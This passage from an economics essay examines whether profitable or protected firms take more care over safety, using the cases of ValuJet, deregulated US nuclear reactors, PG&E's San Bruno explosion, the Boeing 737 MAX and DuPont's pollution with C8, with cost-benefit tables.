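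The same study is one of the few to measure competition directly. Somewhat fewer accidents occurred in months when a few airlines carried a larger share of domestic traffic, although in the main model the result was too weak to rule out chance. The result also concerns market concentration rather than profit.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993. It grew very quickly and was soon making large profits, so one would have expected from Rose's results that it was relatively safe. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

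The aircraft was carrying old oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks and become extremely hot when they operate. SabreTech, ValuJet's maintenance contractor, had packed them for shipment without making them safe. Federal investigators blamed SabreTech for this, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire-suppression equipment in that type of cargo hold.

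A shortage of money can't explain the lack of supervision. ValuJet was profitable partly because it kept costs low by flying old second-hand aircraft and paying other companies to maintain them. Neither practice is reckless in itself, but both require careful oversight, which costs money. An airline that spends less on oversight will report a higher margin until something goes wrong. The smaller Canadian airlines may have had high margins and more accidents for the same reason.

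Inexperience is another possible explanation. Savage notes that the new airlines of the early 1990s were less safe than established ones, unlike those of the early 1980s. He suggests that a new airline may unintentionally spend too little on safety because it is hard to know how much a particular cut will add to the risk. Rose found that airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents. A young airline can earn high profits long before it has that experience.

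ValuJet's owners lost far more than shareholders do after a typical crash. The airline stopped flying in June 1996 under pressure from the FAA and resumed at the end of September. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. ValuJet therefore had a valuable franchise, which the crash endangered. But that gave its managers a reason to supervise SabreTech more closely only if they recognised that poor supervision could cause a crash.

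## Nuclear plants in competitive markets and a protected gas monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, American households could buy electricity or gas from only one company. In return for this monopoly, a state regulator usually set the company's prices to cover its costs and provide a fair return on its investments. A company with $2 billion of approved investment and an allowed return of 10 percent would aim to earn $200 million a year. Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that profit under this system depends on how much capital a firm has prudently invested, not on how efficiently it runs its plants.

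Such a company can expect a steady income for decades, so one might expect it to avoid anything that could endanger its licence. From the late 1990s, many states ended this arrangement for power plants, including nuclear ones, and let competition set the wholesale price of electricity.

### Reactors that lost their regulated prices

Davis and Wolfram (2012) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. The new owners had no captive customers and sold power at the market price. Ownership also became more concentrated, and the three largest companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

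Davis and Wolfram found that the sold reactors' output rose by about 10 percent of capacity, equivalent to 36 more days a year at full power. The gain was similar for reactors of different ages and designs. In the 2011 working paper of the same title, they valued the extra power at about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found that the result held up with more years of data.

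Most of the gain came from shorter outages, which could have been a bad sign for safety. Reactors shut down every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and crews do much of the maintenance then. An owner can shorten an outage by organising the work better or by skipping some of it.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether safety had suffered. She compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that kept regulated prices, allowing for differences in size and technology. If unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, for example, this method would credit the sale with a fall of 2. She used four measures of safety:

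- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, the regulator's response to more serious violations
- the radiation that workers received.

All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors ran more of the time. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

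The improvement may also be smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in a published comment. Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe, so the evidence that safety did not decline is stronger than the evidence that it improved.

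A study of American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power similarly found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

### What an idle reactor costs its owner

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor has running costs of $20 per megawatt-hour and sells its power for $60, a price set by gas or coal plants with higher costs. Its owner loses $960,000 in earnings above running costs for each day it is shut down. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant, which may have more than one reactor. At that rate, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner about $86 million in profit.

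A regulated utility may lose much less from a shutdown because it can often charge its customers for most of the cost of replacement power. Suppose a $3 million repair removes a 10 percent chance of a 60-day shutdown. An independent owner who would lose $1 million a day avoids $6 million in losses on average by making the repair. A utility that can pass nine-tenths of the loss to its customers avoids only $0.6 million. It would gain by putting off the repair if it could keep the $3 million, as utilities often can until the regulator next reviews their prices.

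A fault that could cause an accident can also cause a long shutdown, so an owner who wants to sell more power has a reason to maintain the reactor well. Hausman suggests that this is why safety did not suffer, but she presents it as a hypothesis because her data cover unsafe events, not maintenance decisions.

If she is right, the reactors do not contradict the franchise-value argument. They lost their legal protection but still earned large operating profits, because they were much cheaper to run than competing fossil-fuel plants. The sales also made the owners, rather than the customers, bear any loss of those profits.

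However, an owner who loses $1 million a day by stopping a reactor also has a reason to keep it running when it ought to stop. In 2001 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the commission to wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Until then, the commission had considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

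The available safety data may be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Hausman could not measure that risk directly, so she had to assume that reactors with fewer small events were also less likely to have a catastrophe. Owners also have a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent small events, because limited liability caps their losses. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident.

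Hausman therefore considers strict safety regulation essential. The threat of a long shutdown is a strong incentive partly because the regulator can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs, since it has no future profits to protect. This was a practical concern when she wrote, because cheap natural gas had lowered electricity prices. Two of the sold plants closed, Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 2013 and Vermont Yankee in 2014.

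### Pacific Gas and Electric before the San Bruno explosion

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates its prices and the safety of its gas pipelines. According to the CPUC, three PG&E pipelines carried all the gas used in San Francisco and on the peninsula to its south.

On 9 September 2010, one of the three pipelines exploded in the suburb of San Bruno. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

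The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traced the accident to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. Anyone who inspected the weld then could have seen the flaw, which grew over the years until a rise in pressure burst the pipe. PG&E's programme for finding dangerous pipes had missed it. A pressure test would probably have revealed it, but state and federal rules exempted older pipelines from testing. Similar failings had contributed to PG&E accidents in 1981 and 2008, and the NTSB concluded that the problem was systemic.

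Recent budget cuts can't have caused a flaw from 1956, but budgets may help explain why PG&E did not find it. The company had known for decades that its records were poor. The penalty decision, CPUC (2015), notes that the engineering firm Bechtel warned PG&E in 1984 and 1986 that the company lacked data it needed to judge the risk from its pipelines. After the explosion, PG&E listed more than 23,700 pipe segments in the most heavily populated areas for which it had not found a valid record of a strength test.

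The CPUC's staff claimed that PG&E had the money to do better. They said that between 1999 and 2010 its gas transmission and storage business took in at least $435 million more than its revenue requirement, or about $36 million a year. The revenue requirement is the amount a regulator decides a business needs to cover its costs and earn a fair return. The staff attributed the excess partly to cuts in safety work.

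Meanwhile, the people who ran the pipelines were short of money. An audit for the CPUC found that from 2008 to 2010, PG&E budgeted far less for maintenance and pipeline safety than its gas transmission unit had requested, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commission Opens Penalty Phase in San Bruno Case* (2012). PG&E postponed some safety projects to save money, and its backlog of repairs grew sharply. Spare money in a company therefore does not improve safety unless senior managers give some of it to the people who do the safety work.

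PG&E's spending is still in dispute. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by Brattle, a consulting firm that testified in the case, found that the gas transmission business had spent at least as much as the regulator authorised, and criticised the audit. Both sides could be partly right, because a business can spend its whole authorised budget and still earn more than planned if it sells more than the regulator expected. In that case PG&E would not have diverted money from safety, but it could have afforded to spend more. The CPUC's penalty decision nevertheless concluded that PG&E had put off some necessary pipeline work even though the regulator had let it charge customers for such investments.

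A second audit examined the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes and businesses, and again found that PG&E had spent too little on safety. PG&E disputed some of the audit's findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than it received from customers, according to Claims Journal (2013). According to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, PG&E also collected money for billing and administration that it did not spend on them, and the auditors could not say exactly where the unspent money went.

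In a statement after the first audit, PG&E (2012) accepted that its past gas operations "were not what they should have been".

### What the explosion cost PG&E

In April 2015 the CPUC imposed penalties of $1.6 billion, which shareholders had to pay:

- $850 million for future work on pipeline safety
- $400 million in refunds to gas customers
- a $300 million fine
- about $50 million for other safety measures.

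Most of the $850 million was for capital investments. Utilities normally earn a return on these, but the CPUC did not let PG&E earn one.

The penalties came to roughly a tenth of the value of PG&E's shares, which were worth about $16.4 billion in January 2012. That is far more than the 1.5 percent that an airline's shares typically lost after a fatal crash, but PG&E kept its monopoly and most of its value.

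The penalties could not be much larger without hurting customers in San Francisco, who needed gas that only PG&E had the pipelines to deliver. Consultants for the CPUC's staff estimated that PG&E could pay about $2.25 billion before its credit suffered enough to affect customers. TURN, a consumer group, thought that fines proportional to the violations would probably exceed the company's market value. Even so, it argued that PG&E should pay only as much as it could without raising prices or harming service.

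The basic example shows why this matters. The shortcut still gains 3 and carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The other figures are invented.

| Firm | Future rents | Share lost in a disaster | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected monopoly | 180 | 10% | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| Firm in a competitive market | 70 | 100% | 3.5 | Careful |
| Protected monopoly with a larger penalty | 180 | 40% | 3.6 | Careful |

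The owner's losses from a failure therefore matter more than the legal protection of its market. The independent reactor owners also had an incentive to prevent faults that the table leaves out, because even a minor fault could cost them money immediately, while a neglected pipeline can keep earning the same income for fifty years.

The two cases also differ in government oversight, which may be just as important. Federal inspectors worked full-time at both the sold reactors and the regulated ones, as they do at every American nuclear plant. Oversight of PG&E was much weaker. "For years, PG&E exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight," said Deborah Hersman, then chairman of the NTSB, in a statement that ISHN reported. With stricter inspections, PG&E might have found its bad pipes despite its weak financial incentives.

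In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of violating pipeline safety laws and obstructing the NTSB's investigation, but the maximum fine was only $3 million. Wildfires later cost the company far more. California courts can make a utility pay for property damage from fires its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent. The worst fire, in November 2018, killed 85 people after a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old power line. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and eventually agreed to settlements worth about $25.5 billion. Its share price fell from about $70 in 2017 to under $10.

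The prospect of such losses had not made PG&E replace the hook. Its managers may not have recognised the danger, or they may have expected customers to pay for much of the damage. The chance of customers paying fell only in late 2017, when the CPUC refused to let another utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, charge its customers for the cost of earlier fires.

PG&E came out of bankruptcy in July 2020 with its monopoly intact, though the bankruptcy had cost its owners a great deal. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but the company issued so many new ones that their stake became much smaller.

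## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike PG&E, Boeing had a major competitor, the European company Airbus. By 2010 the two companies built nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Boeing's commercial aircraft division made an operating profit of about $3 billion that year on sales of about $32 billion, a margin of a little over 9 percent. It had orders for more than 3,400 aircraft, about seven years of work at that year's pace.

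Boeing's position was valuable because it was likely to last, even though a margin of 9 percent is modest and Boeing and Airbus often cut prices to win large orders. A newcomer would need many billions of dollars and perhaps a decade to bring out a competing jet. By the franchise-value argument, Boeing should have been very careful, since a dangerous aircraft could cost it decades of profit.

Two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The fullest account of the causes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's emails,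 contracts and test records.

### The decision to keep the 737

The 737 first flew in 1967 and became Boeing's most successful airliner. Its main competitor was the Airbus A320. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel.

Boeing was not alarmed at first. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011, "I don't think we will re-engine the 737." He preferred to design a completely new aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say the airline was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus.

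In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos. It also agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, 100 of them 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the model the following month as the 737 MAX, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. An industry analyst estimated at the time that new engines for the 737 would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

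### Avoiding simulator training

Keeping the 737 also had the advantage that pilots who flew the existing model, the 737 NG, might need only a short course to fly the MAX. An airline that switched to Airbus would have to retrain its 737 pilots in simulators, which is expensive because it takes them off the schedule.

Boeing therefore set a design goal of avoiding an FAA requirement for simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA did require it. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

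The goal influenced the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based check on the aircraft's airspeed readings, which Boeing's newer 787 already had. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The FAA later approved a computer course of about two hours instead.

### MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It used a sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing loses lift. When the sensor registered a steep angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

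The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight. The House committee found that people at Boeing had several warnings.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
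| June 2013 | Staff worry that calling MCAS a new function could mean more training and closer scrutiny | They decide to describe it as an addition to an existing system |
| December 2015 | An employee asks whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS still relies on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds | Hours later the FAA agrees to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
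| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee raises concerns about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues discount them |
| August 2017 | Boeing learns that an alert for disagreement between the sensors doesn't work on most MAXs | It plans a repair for 2020 and doesn't tell the airlines |

Boeing's engineers counted on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, and FAA guidance assumed four seconds. But most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

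### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted one of its MAXs with a second-hand sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail controls, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that step. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

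On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Boeing was not the only cause. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including failings in maintenance and by the crew (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, blamed MCAS, and the NTSB objected that the report paid too little attention to the pilots' response. But the faulty sensors did not come from the same repair shop, and the two airlines had very different safety records. Both accidents involved the MCAS software and its reliance on one sensor.

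### The door plug and the courts

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money went to airlines, $500 million went to victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel filling an unused exit (a door plug) blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 16,000 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. Boeing workers had removed the plug in the factory and put it back without its four bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident.

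In 2025 the NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close door plugs, and none of them was at work when somebody closed this one, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Nobody recorded the job, so it wasn't inspected. The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that since the accident it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing.

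The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed instead to pay a further $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor thought the deal did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no choice.

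Some families appealed and lost in March 2026, and the appeals court refused to rehear the case that May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from the new fund were then about to begin, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX, the 737's former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

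Several civil cases continue. Investors are suing over what Boeing said about the MAX's safety, and one of their class actions was before a federal appeals court in July 2026 (Chiem 2026, *Investors Call Boeing's 7th Circ. Class Cert. Appeal Premature*). Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air claim that Boeing won their order by overstating the aircraft's safety (Law360, *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*).

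### Did airlines have anywhere else to go?

One explanation for Boeing's conduct is that it had too little competition. Passengers rarely choose an aircraft model, so pressure has to come from airlines. An airline that is unhappy with Boeing can turn only to Airbus. It would then have to retrain its pilots, and it would wait years for delivery because other airlines have already reserved most of Airbus's production.

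Southwest's case shows how hard it is for an airline to leave Boeing. It flew only 737s, and the grounding reportedly cost it $67,000 a day for each of its 34 MAXs. In October 2019, a year after the first crash, it still had firm orders for 246 MAXs.

Boeing also resisted customers who wanted more training. In 2017 the 737's chief technical pilot persuaded one airline not to require simulator sessions for the MAX, and later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. Bloomberg has since reported that the airline was Lion Air.

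Airlines were able to put pressure on Boeing in 2011, when American's order from Airbus made Boeing abandon its plans for a new aircraft within months. American wanted lower fuel costs, which an airline can easily compare, but it could not have compared the risk of a software failure. Airlines also gained from the promise of minimal training, which Southwest had written into its contract. More competition for their orders might simply have led to more promises of this kind.

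### Did Boeing hurry to match Airbus?

Another explanation is that Boeing had too much competition. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of simulator work.

The pressure continued after the MAX entered service. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that the production schedule was endangering safety. According to Pierson, he said that the military would stop production in such a situation, and the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing increased production instead of stopping it.

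Competition alone can't explain what went wrong with the MAX, because Airbus faced it too and the A320neo has had no comparable failure. But that is only one comparison, and Airbus had the advantage of moving first. Some of Boeing's worst decisions also came after it had caught up. By March 2017 it had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. Five months later it learned that the sensor alert didn't work on most of the aircraft, and it didn't tell its customers, though doing so probably wouldn't have sent them all to Airbus.

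Both explanations help account for the simulator goal. Switching from the 737 would have been expensive for Boeing's many existing customers, and Boeing wanted to preserve that advantage because Airbus was trying to win them over. A small manufacturer would have had fewer customers to protect, and a monopolist would not have needed to hurry.

This case also shows a limit of the basic condition, which assumes that the gain from a shortcut does not depend on the size of the firm's rents. Suppose that if a firm spent an extra year testing an aircraft, it would lose customers to its rival and, with them, a tenth of its future rents. Skipping the extra tests avoids that loss but adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the firm.

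| Future rents | Average left if the firm takes the extra year | Average left if it hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 81 | 85.5 |
| 900 | 810 | 855 |

The firm does better by hurrying in both cases. Larger rents don't make it more careful, because they increase what it would lose from a delay as well as from a disaster.

### Boeing could have afforded more care

A shortage of money does not convincingly explain the MAX's flaws. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back shares and paid $17.4 billion in dividends, according to research by the economist William Lazonick that the House committee cites. Keeping the 737 saved an estimated $7 billion, about a sixth of what Boeing spent on buybacks.

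Boeing had fewer options in 2011, when it was struggling with the 787. That programme was far over budget and reportedly had production losses of more than $26 billion by early 2015. A new aircraft could also have run far over budget. But Boeing could have made MCAS safer without designing a new aircraft. The MAX already had a second sensor, and after the crashes Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both.

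### Managers who did not see the danger

Franchise value can restrain managers only if they think a disaster is reasonably likely. The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020. At that cost, avoiding a $400 million payment to Southwest would have been worth an added risk of disaster only if that risk was below about 2 percent. If the buyers of all 3,600 MAXs had demanded the same discount of $1 million per plane, the threshold would have been about 19 percent. Boeing's managers seem to have thought the risk was close to zero.

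The way Boeing classified MCAS contributed to this mistake. Boeing's safety assessment rated an MCAS malfunction as "Major", and the Indonesian investigators found that this rating depended on wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. FAA guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion.

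Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total. The "major" standard would allow about 30 malfunctions a year. If pilots mishandled one in a hundred of them, an aircraft would crash about every three years. The "catastrophic" standard would allow fewer than one malfunction every 300 years.

Information about the danger also did not reach the people in charge. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS in 2016. He told the House committee he had not known that the system relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had not heard about the test pilot's 10-second reaction.

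After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The committee revealed this estimate at a hearing in December 2019. Investors were not worried either, and Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the Lion Air crash to $440 just before the Ethiopian one.

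### Short horizons

Even managers who recognised a risk might not have expected to still be in their jobs when it materialised. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. It also gave its technical pilots an award that year for their work on training without simulators. By the time of the first crash, Teal and the programme's general manager had moved to other jobs at Boeing, and the chief technical pilot had left for Southwest.

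Teal's stock options gave him some interest in Boeing's future, but he received them for meeting the schedule, before anyone could know whether the aircraft was safe. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019. He received no severance pay but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. A company can therefore lose billions of dollars while the people who made its decisions remain rich.

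### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA relied on Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to do much of its work. They checked on the agency's behalf that designs met its rules, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

At least four of these employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share that result. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Weak oversight had left PG&E's pipelines uninspected too, but at Boeing there was the added problem that the inspectors depended on the company whose mistakes they were supposed to catch.

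The door-plug failure suggests that better incentives for the company would not have been enough. By then, people at Boeing knew the consequences of building an unsafe aircraft. But factory workers still needed to know how to close a door plug, and the company still needed a way to ensure that someone recorded the work.

### How much Boeing lost

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that before the crashes Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it delivered. At that rate, the $19 billion in costs by January 2020 equalled the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft, or more than a third of the MAX's order book in 2017. The 2025 fine equalled the profit on about 16 to 20 aircraft.

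Boeing also lost ground to Airbus. The companies' own counts of commercial aircraft deliveries show the change:

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

The 2019 figure mainly reflects the grounding, during which Boeing could not deliver the MAX. In 2024 a strike stopped work for almost two months, and the FAA limited production after the door-plug failure.

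Boeing's shares fell by 19 percent between 1 March and 2 December 2019, before the pandemic. That was a much bigger loss than airlines' shareholders typically suffered after a fatal crash, or than PG&E's shareholders suffered from the San Bruno penalties. At the end of 2025 Boeing's shares were worth about $217, half their price before the second crash. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to the MAX, because the pandemic and losses on defence contracts also hurt the company, and in 2024 it issued many new shares.

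Boeing's orders recovered more than its share price did. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAXs in 2020, when the pandemic had also left airlines with too many aircraft. But in 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018. Airlines that left Boeing's queue would have had to join the back of Airbus's, so Boeing could keep many customers whose trust it had damaged.

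## DuPont and the chemical C8

Managers at DuPont, an American chemical company, believed that their profits from Teflon depended on a toxic chemical, whereas Boeing could have earned its profits from a safer 737 MAX. DuPont led the market for Teflon, a non-stick material that one of its scientists had discovered in the 1930s. From 1951 it made Teflon with perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which it called C8.

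C8 stabilises the reaction that produces Teflon. It does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont used C8 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of the chemical through its smokestacks, into the Ohio River and into landfills, from which it leached into drinking wells.

Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used those documents to work out what the company's managers stood to gain and lose. They chose DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely polluter, since it had a good name to protect, a reputation for long-term thinking and plenty of money for safety.

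### What DuPont knew

| Date | What DuPont learned about C8 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | It enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits |
| 1970 | It was highly toxic when inhaled |
| 1978 | Workers at the plant had raised liver enzymes |
| 1979 | It killed dogs in laboratory tests |
| 1981 | Rat fetuses exposed to it developed eye and nostril defects |
| 1984 | It was in the tap water of nearby communities |
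| 1988 | It caused cancer in animals |

The 1981 finding came from 3M, which supplied the chemical. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had been pregnant while working with C8, and two had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. Seven babies are too few to prove a link, but DuPont's guidelines treated a rate of 20 percent as alarming. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

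DuPont was much more careful with its workers than with its neighbours. By 1984 it had set strict exposure limits for employees, but the record of that year's key meeting contains no discussion of a safe level for the public. Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies suffer little reputational damage when they harm outsiders rather than people they do business with.

The managers did not know how much harm C8 would do. A memo about the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales have posted the memo online, along with the results of the water tests and the pregnancy study.

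### The choice in 1984

The heads of DuPont's business units met in May 1984 to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared for a very profitable business and chose to continue without the equipment. Production then more than doubled.

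According to the memo, giving up C8 would endanger profits of $100 million to $200 million a year. An incinerator to destroy the waste would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The running cost was at most 1 percent of the profits at stake, so a lack of financial slack can't explain the decision.

To compare the options, Shapira and Zingales converted all later gains and losses into their value in 1984.

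| Item | Value in 1984 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Profits from using C8 | About $1.1 billion | Profits last until 2013 and grow with inflation; discount rate of 17.1%, which allows for business risk |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million | Running costs rise with inflation; discount rate of 5.6% after inflation |
| Harm to people nearby | $369 million | Six diseases among 70,000 people; each death valued at $3.6 million |
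| Penalties | About $100 million | Payments up to 2017; discount rate of 9.8% |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It leaves out environmental damage, harm to people who lived further away, and illness after 2013. Even so, it is almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator, so the incinerator would have been well worth its cost to society.

DuPont paid its penalties over two decades:

- In 1997 West Virginia fined it $200,000.
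- In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for about $107 million, and agreed to fund health research and medical monitoring worth around $350 million.
- That year it also paid $16.5 million to settle charges by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it had failed to disclose information.
- In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits by people with diseases linked to C8.

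These payments total more than $1.1 billion, but most came so late that they would have mattered little in 1984. At a discount rate of 9.8 percent, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents then.

If being caught would cost DuPont $100 million, buying the incinerator for about $19 million was better for shareholders than polluting only if the chance of being caught was above 19 percent. Giving up C8 altogether would not have paid even if DuPont were certain to be caught, because it would have lost $1.1 billion in profits to avoid $100 million in penalties.

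The 19 percent figure is sensitive to the interest rate. Shapira and Zingales used the rate on three-month Treasury bills, but ten-year government debt paid 13.5 percent at the time of the meeting. The table shows the results of their method at that rate and at a lower one.

| Interest rate | Inflation | Cost of incinerator | Penalties | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $34 million | $304 million | 11% |
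| 9.8% | 4.2% | $18.8 million | $100 million | 19% |
| 13.5% | 4.2% | $12 million | $43 million | 27% |

The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all of DuPont's penalties. The plant had been releasing C8 since 1951, so some of the harm had probably already happened. If the incinerator would have prevented only half the penalties, the break-even chance would be about 38 percent.

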